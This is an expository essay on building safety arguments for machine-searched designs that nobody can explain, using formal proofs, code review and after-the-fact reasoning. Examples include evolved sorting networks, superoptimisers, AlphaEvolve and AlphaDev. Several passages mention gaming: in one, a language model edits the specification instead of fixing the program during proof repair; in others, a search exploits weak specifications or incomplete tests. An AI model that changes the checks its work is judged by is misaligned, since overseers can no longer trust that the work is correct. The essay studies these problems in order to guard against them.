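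Engineers could also test the antenna against its full specification, which consisted of a few numbers at two frequencies over a limited range of angles. A test chamber can cover all of that, whereas the load balancer has a vast number of possible combinations of experts, replicas and loads. When the orbit changed, the antenna's requirements gained a new line, so the team knew at once what to check the old design against.

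Finally, the simulator applied well-established laws of electromagnetism, which hold for unusual shapes too, and measurements in the chamber provided an independent check on its results. The same laws explained why four identical arms would not work in the new orbit. The engineers could therefore predict how a class of antennas would behave without a design rationale for any individual bend.

Being a physical object would not have been enough, because Thompson's tone detector was also physical and its task was easy to measure. But it was an active circuit, and nobody could calculate beforehand how temperature would affect its timing.

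NASA's standard of proof was also lower than the one for airliners. The mission was planned to last three months, mainly to test new technology, so nobody had to show that the antenna would fail less than once in a billion hours.

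## Formal verification of designs nobody can explain

Measurements in a test chamber could cover everything the antenna had to do. For some programs and digital circuits, engineers can go further and use formal verification to prove that the design gives a correct output for every possible input. Software usually checks the steps of the proof. The proof concerns only the design and its specification, so it works equally well however the design was produced. Formal verification is therefore the best counterexample to the idea that a safety argument needs a design rationale.

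### An evolved network that sorts 16 numbers

A sorting network for 16 numbers carries them on 16 parallel wires and applies a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which swaps the numbers on two wires if they are in the wrong order. The goal is to use as few comparators as possible, but the minimum is hard to find. Hillis (1990) recounts the history for 16 inputs in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. In 1962 Bose and Nelson needed 65 comparators and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others got down to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and 60 in 1969.

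Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 networks and scored each one by how many sample inputs it sorted correctly. The best network had 65 comparators. Hillis then evolved the test inputs too, rewarding those that exposed mistakes, so the tests adapted as the networks changed. This produced a network with 61 comparators, one more than the record. Hillis started the search with 32 comparators that most of the best known networks share. The rest were random at first, and no engineer chose their final positions.

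Checking such a network directly would mean testing all 16! (about 21 trillion) orders in which 16 different numbers can arrive. Under the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every string of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers, so only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases need testing.

To see why, suppose a network fails on some list and puts a 9 ahead of a 4. If we replace every number above 4 in the input with a 1 and every other number with a 0, no two numbers reverse their order. Some become equal, but swapping equal numbers changes nothing. The comparators therefore move the zeros and ones just as they moved the original numbers, and the output has a 1 ahead of a 0. So a network that fails on some list also fails on some string of zeros and ones.

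A computer can try all 65,536 strings in well under a second. If the network passes, an assessor can set *q*, the probability that it has no faults, very close to 1 without knowing why any comparator is there. Hillis does not report running the winning network on every string, but anyone with the published diagram can do it.

The same check also works for changes to the design. An engineer who suspects that a comparator is unnecessary can delete it and run the strings again. Testing all 61 single deletions takes about 4 million runs.

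Brute force becomes impractical for larger networks, because each extra input doubles the number of strings to test. With 64 inputs, a computer testing a billion strings a second would need almost 600 years. Ken Batcher's 63-comparator network from 1964 comes from a general method that sorts two halves and then merges them, so a single proof about merging covers much larger networks of the same kind. An evolved network with 64 inputs would come with no such proof, though a more efficient checker might still verify it.

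### Checking a new design against an old one

An older design can also serve as the specification. A superoptimiser searches for the shortest or fastest program that does the same thing as an existing one. Massalin described the first in *Superoptimizer* (1987). Massalin's program tried every sequence of one machine instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. One task was to return −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A compiler used nine instructions, and clever programmers could manage with six. The search found a four-instruction program with no comparisons or jumps.

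In the table below, *x* is the input and *y* is a second stored number whose starting value doesn't matter. The carry is a one-bit flag in the processor.

| Instruction | *x* negative | *x* zero | *x* positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double *x*, moving its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract both *y* and the carry from *y* | *y* = −1 | *y* = 0 | *y* = 0 |
| Negate *x*, setting the carry if *x* was not zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
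| Double *y* and add the carry | *y* = −1 | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |

Massalin called the logic "really convoluted" but could explain it afterwards in roughly these terms. The explanation skips a case that the program handles correctly. The lowest number that fits in 32 bits is −2,147,483,648, and doubling it overflows to 0. Going by the explanation, the third instruction would then leave the carry at 0, making the final answer −2. The program avoids this error because the third instruction also subtracts the old carry, which is 1. Massalin tested this function on every number from −1,024 to 1,024, but only a test that included the lowest number, such as a run through all 4.3 billion possible inputs, would have revealed a failure here.

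Massalin's first version proved equivalence by converting both programs into logical formulas and comparing them, but it could check only about 40 candidates a second and never got beyond three instructions. Massalin replaced this with quick tests, which handled 50,000 candidates a second, and inspected the programs that passed by hand. Massalin's superoptimiser with these tests therefore depended on a person understanding the program it found, which is feasible for a program of 4 to 13 instructions.

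Later tools search more widely and check more by machine. STOKE, described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), searches at random and uses a large share of the nearly 400 instruction types of a modern processor, whereas Massalin had to restrict the choice to between 10 and 15. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines random search with verified compilation, which includes a proof that the machine code does what the source program specifies. The proof lets people trust the code without following the order of its instructions. CryptOpt is applied to cryptography, where programmers have often written the most speed-critical routines by hand. Its search produced the fastest known arithmetic code on recent Intel processors for two cryptographic systems, one in the standard that protects web connections and the other used by Bitcoin.

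AlphaEvolve's change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), is a simpler case. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and the search was meant to reduce its area and power consumption. The change removed unnecessary bits. For example, two 4-bit numbers add up to at most 15 + 15 = 30, which fits in 5 bits. If an adder has a sixth output bit, that bit is always 0, and a computer can confirm this by trying all 256 pairs of inputs.

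Suppose the rest of the chip never sends the adder a number above 7. The sum is then at most 14, so the fifth bit is unnecessary too. But removing it relies on an assumption about the circuit's surroundings, as the unprotected conversion on Ariane 5 did. A check that includes the assumption would approve the smaller adder, which could then give wrong sums if a later chip sent it larger numbers. The assumption therefore has to be recorded with the circuit. Google DeepMind does not say which kind of bit AlphaEvolve removed.

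The TPU's designers also confirmed that the change was correct, and the software that turns the design into gates independently made the same simplification. People could understand this change, so it is weak evidence about designs that nobody can explain. The later circuit that Jeff Dean called counterintuitive would be a better test, but Google DeepMind's announcement gives no details of how engineers verified it.

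In another project, AlphaEvolve rewrote compiler-generated code for attention, the central calculation in most large language models, and made it 32% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, so this proof required people to work out why the code was right.

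Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by letting the search change only things that cannot affect correctness, as Google did with its data-centre scheduler. Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks. The choice of rule affects how long a multiplication takes but not the operation it performs. The new rule made these multiplications 23% faster on average.

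### What a proof about a loop needs

According to *SuperCoder* (2025), research on superoptimisation has focused on very short programs without loops. Loops make proofs harder because a loop may repeat any number of times, so a proof cannot simply cover every step.

Take the engineer who timed a sensor's replies for a week and needed the slowest one. This loop finds it in a list `a` of `n` reply times, numbered from 0:

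```
best = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > best:
        best = a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that `best` ends up as one of the reply times and that no reply time is longer. To prove this, an engineer needs an invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. Here the invariant is that `best` is the longest of the first `i` times. The proof has four steps:

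1. At the start, `i` is 1 and `best` is the first time, so the invariant is true.
2. Each round compares `best` with one more time and keeps the longer, so the invariant stays true.
3. When the loop stops, `i` equals `n`, so `best` is the longest of all the times.
4. The loop must stop, because `n − i` falls by 1 in every round.

A programmer who wrote this loop would know the invariant, because it is the idea behind the code. Now suppose a search found this program instead:

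```
lo = 0
hi = n - 1
while lo < hi:
    if a[lo] < a[hi]:
        lo = lo + 1
    else:
        hi = hi - 1
```

The answer is `a[lo]` when the loop stops. This program is also correct, but the old invariant is no use because no variable holds the longest time so far. The new proof needs the invariant that some time still between `lo` and `hi` equals the longest time in the whole list. Each round discards a time only when another one in that range is at least as long, so this remains true until one time is left. This invariant isn't in the specification, so somebody has to work it out from the program.

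An invariant is therefore part of a design rationale. It explains why the loop works, though not why the designer preferred that loop to another. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between two programs that find the largest number in a list. The longer program's proof follows directly from the specification, while the shorter program's proof needs a more general fact about any starting value, which has no counterpart in the specification.

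An experiment in *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. A language model wrote four programs for each of 73 programming tasks, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion. The model also added the invariants and other facts that an automatic verifier needed. The verifier accepted 96 of the 292 programs at first, and 154 after two rounds of repairs. It accepted at least one program for 49 tasks, while the most successful of the four types covered only 44.

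A program may fail verification because it is wrong, or because nobody has found the right invariant. A design rationale makes it easier for engineers to tell which. Without one, they can use the search to generate several different programs and keep one they can prove correct, though it may not be the fastest.

A failed proof can also reveal a missing assumption. Verifiers normally require a proof that a program never reads outside a list. For the loops above, this means the list must contain at least one reply time. The evolved load balancer that crashed with 8 experts would have failed this check, because it tried to read 20 entries from a list of 8. To complete the proof, somebody would have had to fix the batch size or state that there are always at least 20 experts. Either way, the unwritten assumption would have come to light without anyone having to think of testing 8 experts.

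### Searching for a program and its proof together

If proofs need facts that a search doesn't normally record, the evaluator can require the search to supply them by rejecting any program without a valid proof, just as it rejects one that doesn't compile. Li and colleagues trace this arrangement to George Necula's "proof-carrying code" of 1997, in which the supplier of a program provides a proof and the recipient checks it with trusted software. The recipient then doesn't need to trust the supplier, which might be a company, a language model or an evolutionary search.

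*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) uses the term "vericoding" for generating programs that come with such proofs. The benchmark tests this in three verification languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares the same three languages on classical algorithms and describes a verified program as a combination of an implementation, a specification and a proof.

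Most such systems write the program first and then try to prove it correct. If the proof fails, the language model patches the program and the proof in turn, sometimes for hours. Li and colleagues have the model plan both together, following Edsger Dijkstra's 1976 advice to develop a program and its proof "hand in hand". The plan sets out how the program will divide the work and which facts will connect its steps to the specification. The model then writes the program and proof in Lean, whose checker accepts or rejects the result.

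Li and colleagues tried this with four language models, allowing up to $30 and three hours per task. The table shows the best result with any of the models:

| Tasks | Solved without joint planning | Solved with joint planning |
|---|---|---|
| 189 textbook-style tasks | 72% | 77% |
| 77 classical algorithms | 40% | 48% |
| 108 tasks based on real software libraries | 18% | 22% |

These plans are closer to a design rationale than a log of scores is. They name the facts that the program relies on, and the model rejects a candidate plan if, for example, those facts would not imply the specification. But Li and colleagues warn that searching for simple proofs can lead to inefficient programs. A program that finds an item in a sorted list by checking every entry in turn is much easier to verify than one that repeatedly halves the list, but it is far slower on long lists.

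### A proof that nobody has read

A machine-checked proof can also be as hard to understand as the design it concerns. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to check by hand, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and versions of the kernel in several programming languages guard against bugs in any one of them. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers used have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

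The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result the next day. Alpöge did not yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). So the check was complete before anyone could fully explain why the hypothesis is true.

Specifications are easier to get right in mathematics, though. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line. Mathematicians had agreed on what this means long before Alpöge began, and its meaning doesn't depend on the physical world. The certifiers still had to confirm that the proof added no unproven assumptions and that the statement in Lean matched the original hypothesis, because a flawless proof of a different statement would not have settled the question. They could compare the Lean version with a statement that was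 already precise, whereas developers of a medical device have to write the specification themselves, and it has to describe patients, sensors and faults.

### Requirements missing from the specification

A valid proof cannot make up for a missing requirement. The bath controller, for example, would pass verification with part C still in it, because both of its written requirements allow part C.

Search makes weak specifications more dangerous because it can find designs that satisfy them without doing what was intended. Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a search for the fastest program might well select that program. The specification also has to require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Sorting networks meet this requirement automatically, since comparators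 can only swap numbers.

Li and colleagues looked for such weaknesses when they turned 108 real software libraries into tasks. They checked that each library's behaviour satisfied the new specification, then changed the library's code and checked whether the specification ruled out the altered behaviour. On average, it ruled out 98.6% of the changes. This is a good way to test a specification, but it requires a program that already does what people want, and a new kind of controller has no such reference.

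The specification also has to stay fixed while the search runs. Yu and Martins warn that a language model trying to repair a failed proof may change the specification instead of the program, so they froze each specification once a verifier confirmed that it agreed with the task's examples. They add that this agreement doesn't prove that a specification captures the whole task.

Formal specifications often omit running time. In two of the collections that Li and colleagues used, the specifications did not limit it, and language models sometimes produced correct programs whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the input. Li and colleagues had to add an instruction in ordinary language about the expected method or speed. Most of the weaknesses that AIChilles found concerned running time or memory, so a proof that the outputs were right would have missed those too. Developers can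 write time limits into a specification, but somebody must first realise that they matter.

Proofs also rely on a model of the hardware. A proof about a program assumes that the processor follows its manual, and a proof about a digital circuit usually treats every signal as either 0 or 1. Thompson's tone detector did not fit such a model, since it relied on some cells that had no path to the output. AlphaEvolve's TPU change was less exposed to this problem because AlphaEvolve wrote it in Verilog, a standard language for describing digital hardware, rather than adjusting the physical chip directly. Even so, a proof about 0s and 1s does not show that signals arrive on time or that the chip does not overheat, so chip engineers check both separately.

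## Code review when there is no author to ask

A proof covers only what somebody thought to specify. Code review gives software teams another chance to notice what the specification left out, because a second person usually reads each change before the team accepts it and can question the author. If a search found the program, the reviewer can still read the code, but there is no author to ask why a particular line was chosen.

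### What reviewers want to know

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code reviews at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013) and found that people reviewed mainly to find bugs, but that the reviews were less about bugs than people expected. Reviews also spread knowledge through a team and produced alternative solutions. According to *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), understanding the change was the clearest challenge to emerge from Bacchelli and Bird's interviews.

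*Not One to Rule Them All* describes a study in which rationale was the most important information for understanding a change, and reviewers relied mainly on the author's description to get it. Missing rationale is also a frequent cause of confusion, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). One reviewer in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) wanted to know "what are we trying to solve here, really?", and many others opened the original request for the change to find out.

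Wurzel Gonçalves (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, observed ten experienced reviewers during 25 reviews and found that they compared each change with the solution they had expected and with an ideal one. If the change differs, a reviewer will naturally ask why, and the author can often answer by explaining why they rejected an alternative. For example, the engineer who set the 200 ms timeout could explain that 300 ms would leave too little time to switch to the backup.

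### Reviewing changes that an AI wrote

Bird returned to the subject 13 years later, when developers were using AI to write much of their code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as intent and design, and 14% disagreed. The survey also asked how often reviewers met certain problems, and whether this had changed since AI began writing code:

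| Problem | At least half the time | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of code changes have improved, but authors have become less able to explain their changes. Presumably language models now write many of the descriptions. One interviewee often asked authors why they had done something and was told that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. However, these are impressions from people at a single company, and the survey found no clear change in how often reviewers lacked the reasoning they needed.

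Reviewers can also no longer save time by reading a trusted colleague's code less closely. One interviewee now gives every change the scrutiny an intern's work would get. Another blocked a change and received a very similar one a month later.

In this kind of programming, somebody at least asked for each change and could have read it before submitting it. LLM-driven program evolution makes thousands of changes that nobody asked for individually. A reviewer's objection to one of them affects later searches only if somebody builds it into the evaluator or the instructions.

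### A cache rule, question by question

In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used a search of this kind to write rules for a cache, a small, fast store for data that a computer may need again. When the cache is full, the rule gives each stored object a priority score, and the cache removes the object with the lowest score. The search produced 500 rules. The evaluator replayed a week of requests from one virtual machine and measured how often the requested object was missing from the cache.

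The winning rule is about 20 lines long. An object gains 20 points for each use. It loses one point for every 300 units of time since its last use and one for every 500 bytes of size. It gains 25 points if its last use was less than 1,000 time units ago and loses 15 if it has had fewer than three uses. The rule makes about a dozen such adjustments in all.

Suppose an engineer has to review this rule before a company uses it:

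| Reviewer's question | What the reviewer can learn from the code | What would take a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule do? | All of it, since the arithmetic is simple | Nothing |
| Why divide the time by 300? | Unused objects lose points gradually | Whether 300 suits this workload or is just a number the model wrote |
| What does it assume? | It needs sizes, use counts and a list of recently removed objects | Which patterns of requests it depends on |
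| What else did the search try? | Nothing | Why the other 499 rules did worse |
| When should we replace it? | Nothing | Which changes in the workload would make it a bad choice |

The scores help a little with the last question. Dwivedula and colleagues tried the rule on 105 such recordings, and it beat all 14 standard rules on 48% of them. An engineer with a new workload cannot tell from the code or the scores whether the rule would beat all 14 there too.

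One line of the rule appears to compare two different kinds of quantity. It takes 30 points from an object if the time of its last use, which is a clock reading, is below the 75th percentile of the ages in the cache, which are lengths of time. Dwivedula and colleagues describe this as a penalty for old objects. But if the clock counts seconds from zero and the 75th percentile stays at 3,600, the penalty would apply only to objects last used in the first hour of the week.

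A human author could admit a mistake or explain what the reviewer had misread. Here, the search kept the line because the whole program scored well. The line might be a harmless mistake, or the other adjustments might compensate for it, as part B of the bath controller does for part A. If they do compensate, correcting the line could make the rule worse.

Dwivedula and colleagues expect programmers to supervise such searches instead of writing the logic, so a reviewer can still ask the programmers what the evaluator measures and what it leaves out. Their answers can expose serious gaps. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes a project in which the engineers' first tests of one operation missed some values in a small lookup table. They had to extend the tests to all the values so that the search could not exploit the gap.

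### Google's scheduling rule

The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres is much easier to review. Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines, and each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory, its remaining processor capacity is stranded because no other job can use it.

Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

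| Machine | Free before | *c* | *m* | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 cores, 24 GB |
| B | 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 | 2 cores, 56 GB |
| C | 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 cores, 8 GB |

Machine B ranks last, and a reviewer can see why: the job would leave it with plenty of memory but few cores to use it. The terms *c* + *m* are harder to justify. They rank machine A above machine C, which is fuller. A common approach to packing problems does the opposite, filling the fullest machine that has room so that emptier ones stay free for large jobs. Google DeepMind reports how well the rule works but does not explain why it ranks emptier machines higher. This ranking may suit Google's mixture of jobs, or the search may have kept *c* + *m* only because they appeared alongside useful terms.

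The names in the program don't help either. The name "residuals" for *c* and *m* suggests what the job leaves over, but they are the shares it takes. A reviewer might also ask whether any job needs no memory, because the rule would then divide by zero, and only somebody who knows Borg could answer.

Google could accept the rule without answers to all these questions because a poor score does limited harm. Borg applies the rule only to machines it has already found able to run the job, so a bad choice wastes capacity but does not put a job on a machine without room for it. Google also tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

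Google could also have used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. According to Google DeepMind, the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which the company considers essential for such an important system. Google's later announcements add little about the rule. Google Cloud repeats the 0.7% figure when presenting AlphaEvolve to customers. Google DeepMind's 2026 update calls AlphaEvolve a core component of its infrastructure and lists newer uses, including rules for caches, but gives no new figure for the scheduler.

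Many evolved programs are long. Zhou and colleagues tested one rule that had grown from 45 lines to 456, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's programs often run to thousands of lines.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines in LLVM

Reviewers had more chance to ask questions when the team behind AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that searches for short, fast programs, offered some of the system's sorting routines to the LLVM project, which maintains a widely used library for the programming language C++. The routines sort three, four or five items, and the library also uses such routines as building blocks for longer sorts. According to LLVM's description of the change, reinforcement learning generated the new routines, and they were faster in tests on three kinds of processor.

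Sorting code normally compares two items and jumps to different instructions depending on the result. The processor predicts which way each jump will go, and a wrong prediction slows the code down. The new routines use conditional moves, which select a value without jumping.

The review took place in a public thread, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022). Nikolas Klauser and Arthur O'Dwyer commented first, on 26 January, and both said they had not yet studied the code closely. Klauser asked why the team had restricted the routines to integers and why some results for four items were poor. Marco Gelmi, who had submitted the change, explained that the poor results came from repeatedly sorting items in the same order. The processor then predicts almost every branch correctly, so removing branches gains nothing.

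Gelmi extended the routines to floating-point numbers after measuring a benefit. Klauser then suggested covering a wider group of data types. Gelmi tried one and found that sorting four items became 14% slower on an ARM processor, apparently because the compiler had not produced conditional moves.

O'Dwyer kept asking the team to include pointers (memory addresses of other data) or "explain why not". The explanation revealed an assumption that is missing from the description of the change. The new routines call the comparison function more often on average, and programmers who sort pointers often supply a slow one of their own.

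When sorting three items, a routine with jumps can stop after two comparisons if the items are already in order or reversed. The other four orders need three comparisons, so the average is (2 × 2 + 4 × 3)/6 ≈ 2.67. A routine without jumps always makes three. Suppose that avoiding wrong guesses saves 5 nanoseconds per sort. The routine without jumps is then faster only if a comparison takes less than 15 nanoseconds. Comparing two integers takes far less time than that, but comparing two customer records might not.

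Louis Dionne, another reviewer, restated the assumption in plain terms, asked whether that was correct, and suggested using the routines only with simple comparison functions. Dionne also wanted more tests because the library's existing ones seemed lacking. The team restricted the routines to a few comparison functions known to benefit, and Dionne accepted the change on 6 April. The new tests checked that the output was in order and contained the same items as the input. In August 2024, according to LLVM's change log, Klauser simplified the surrounding code but kept the choice between sorting with and without jumps.

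The reviewers mostly asked where the routines would work well, not what each instruction was for. Tests can settle whether such a short routine sorts correctly, since five different numbers have only 120 possible orders. The review added a missing part of the design rationale by establishing when the routines are worth using, and the team built that condition into the code. The team could supply the condition because it understood why avoiding jumps saves time. If it had known only that the scores went up, it would have needed another round of experiments to answer O'Dwyer's question about pointers.

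### Maintaining a patch that a machine wrote

Someone has to maintain a change after it passes review. In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (2012), Zachary Fry, Bryan Landau and Westley Weimer studied how well people could maintain patches, which are small changes that fix bugs. People had written some of the patches, and the rest came from automatic repair, in which a search alters a faulty program until it passes its tests. More than 150 participants did tasks that tested their understanding of 40 patches for 32 real bugs. The machine-made patches were slightly harder to maintain than the human ones, but the trend reversed when the researchers added automatically generated documentation to the machine-made patches.

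The documentation summarised what each patch did and where it applied, but gave no rationale. The result therefore suggests that part of the difficulty was in reading the code. It also dates from long before language models could write whole programs.

Later work raised doubts about whether such patches were correct. Zichao Qi and colleagues (2015) re-examined published patches from three repair systems and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong. Most of the wrong patches in effect deleted part of what the program was supposed to do. Yida Tao and colleagues (2014) had 95 people fix bugs, some with a machine-made patch as a hint. Good patches helped, but people given bad ones did worse than people who knew only where the bug was. Documentation that makes a patch easier to follow may therefore do harm if the patch is wrong.

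### Small steps and written reasons

A searched change is easier to review if the search makes only a small edit at each step and a reviewer checks every edit that led to the winner. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that unrelated edits in a large change can hide the important ones. With the bath controller, a reviewer would be more likely to notice the pair of parts A and B by checking small edits than by reading the finished program. If an edit only added part B, which subtracts 2 degrees from the reading, the reviewer would ask why the reading was 2 degrees too high and would soon find part A.

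A small change can lack an explanation just as a large one can. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment, which found no evidence that splitting up a change helped reviewers understand its rationale.

Reviewing small steps also takes time. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for faster matrix multiplication needed 15 mutations. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take seven and a half hours. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week on all their reviews.

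A more serious drawback is that the search may miss good designs, because some improvements need several changes at once. In the encryption project, AlphaEvolve did not speed up the whole procedure when engineers let it change only isolated operations. When they let it change several parts together and scored it on the whole procedure, the running time fell from 10 ms to 5.6 ms.

The engineers nevertheless added their eventual gains to a public code library as three separate changes, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives a reason for each:

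| Change | Time | Reason | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle eight rounds of a loop together | 10 → 7.8 ms | The rounds share data, which the chip can then reuse | The shared data fit in the chip's own memory |
| Split a large block of data in two | 7.8 → 6.3 ms | The chip can load data while it calculates | The compiler arranges the loading this way |
| Remove a conversion to 8-bit integers | 6.3 → 3.5 ms | The existing number format is already precise enough | The values lie between 0 and 255 |

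A team can therefore let a search make large changes and still review them in small pieces, if each piece works separately. The last row also shows why a written reason is useful. The number format there holds every whole number up to 256 exactly but rounds 257 to 256. If somebody changed the encryption method in a way that produced larger values, the results could be wrong, and anyone who had read the reason would know to check.

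Requiring a written reason with every change is popular with reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 26% named more context on the author's intent as one of their two most helpful strategies, almost as many as chose having authors review their own work first. The survey measured opinion, and Newman and colleagues caution that it does not show the strategy works.

When search finds a change, someone has to work out the reason for it before writing it down. The LLVM review took ten weeks from the first comments to acceptance, even though it covered only three short routines and the team understood the main idea. A language model can easily write a reason for every edit, but a reviewer who trusts a false reason may stop asking questions. Even a true reason can cause trouble if people or AI systems apply it too rigidly. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had seen AI agents follow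 old design decisions that were "never intended to be that strict".

A team that rejects every change it cannot explain will also lose some useful designs. A strict reviewer might have made Google remove *c* + *m* from its scheduling rule, which might have lost part of the 0.7%. A team could instead accept the change but limit where it applies, as the LLVM reviewers did. For example, a company could use the cache rule only on the workload that the evaluator replayed, and return to a standard rule if requested objects were missing from the cache too often.

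## Reconstructing reasons after the search

A team can try to work out the reasons for a searched design afterwards, as well as limiting where the design applies. A rationale can be useful without matching the true history, as Parnas and Clements pointed out for hand-designed programs. But it must be true of the design, and a reason can fit a design very well and still be wrong.

Two engineers might explain the 200 ms timeout found by the search differently. One suggests that healthy replies in the simulator take up to 190 ms, so a shorter limit would cut some of them off. The other suggests that no healthy reply takes longer than 120 ms, but the search happened to try only multiples of 100 ms, and 200 ms scored best because 100 ms was too short and 300 ms too slow. Both explanations fit the score, but a 150 ms timeout would cause false alarms if the first is right and none if the second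 is. One more simulator run, at 150 ms, would show which explanation is right. The difference matters because the timeout has a margin of 10 ms under the first explanation and 80 ms under the second.

One reasonable test of whether a reconstructed reason belongs in a safety argument is whether it correctly predicts what fails when somebody removes a part or changes the conditions. Before running the experiment, the engineer should write down a prediction that a wrong reason would probably get wrong. Suppose the engineer gives a reason even odds of being right, a right reason passes every experiment, and a wrong one passes each experiment half the time. After five independent passes, the probability that the reason is right is 1/(1 + 0.5⁵), or about 97%. If a wrong reason would instead pass 95% of the time, as is often the case when the prediction is that the program will keep working, five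 passes raise the probability only to 1/(1 + 0.95⁵), or about 56%.

### Removing parts from a chip that people understand

The obvious way to learn what a part does is to remove it and see what stops working. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* reports this experiment on a hand-designed processor that runs old video games. People already know how the chip works, so the experiment tested the method. The researchers disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting.

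Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game, but they carry out simple operations such as addition and have no special connection to any game. The researchers therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The removals correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but a game's need for a transistor does not establish the transistor's purpose. An engineer could test whether a transistor serves only Donkey Kong or is part of an adder by removing it and running programs that were not in the original experiment. If it serves only Donkey Kong, they will all run, but if it is part of an adder, any that rely on the same addition will fail.

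### Thompson and Layzell's analysis of the tone detector

In 1999 Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis of the tone detector that Thompson had evolved on a chip. They warned that an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate functions, so they focused on questions that would matter to an engineer who wanted to use it.

One of these questions was whether the circuit would keep working for a long time. Even a simple circuit can run normally for a long period and then suddenly behave differently without any outside cause. A search that tests each candidate for a few seconds cannot detect this.

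Thompson and Layzell first drew the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The drawing contained several loops, which can feed a gate's output back to its own input and keep the circuit changing unpredictably. But whenever the input signal is high, the logic breaks most of these loops and forces their gates to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. The one remaining loop, which supplies the output, also settles.

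Each high pulse of the input returns the whole circuit to a stable state, so an internal disturbance cannot build up over hours or days. Thompson and Layzell therefore concluded that long-term faults of this kind were highly unlikely, a claim the search's scores could not have supported.

But the same finding made the circuit more mysterious. A high pulse lasts 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. The output takes the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, so something must have stored the pulse's length. Thompson and Layzell looked for activity during the pulse by measuring power consumption, bringing internal signals out to a pin one at a time, and building a small circuit to catch signals too brief to observe directly. They found none. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could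 tell the tones apart.

They then traced the circuit's ancestry back to the first version that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, this ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its parent always oscillated at the lower rate. Yet the two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input it did not use. The history showed at which step the ability appeared, but not how that step worked. It was still evidence against the theory that brief signals were circulating in the loops, because the loops had not changed.

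In the final circuit, one group of cells starts to oscillate after each pulse, and how they oscillate depends on the pulse's length. The other cells convert this difference into a steady output, and the delays on the connections between them are crucial. This explained why some cells mattered although they had no path to the output. They all lie on or beside the route of the delayed signals. If they matter because they alter the delays, changing the delays directly should disrupt the circuit in a similar way, and in simulation it did.

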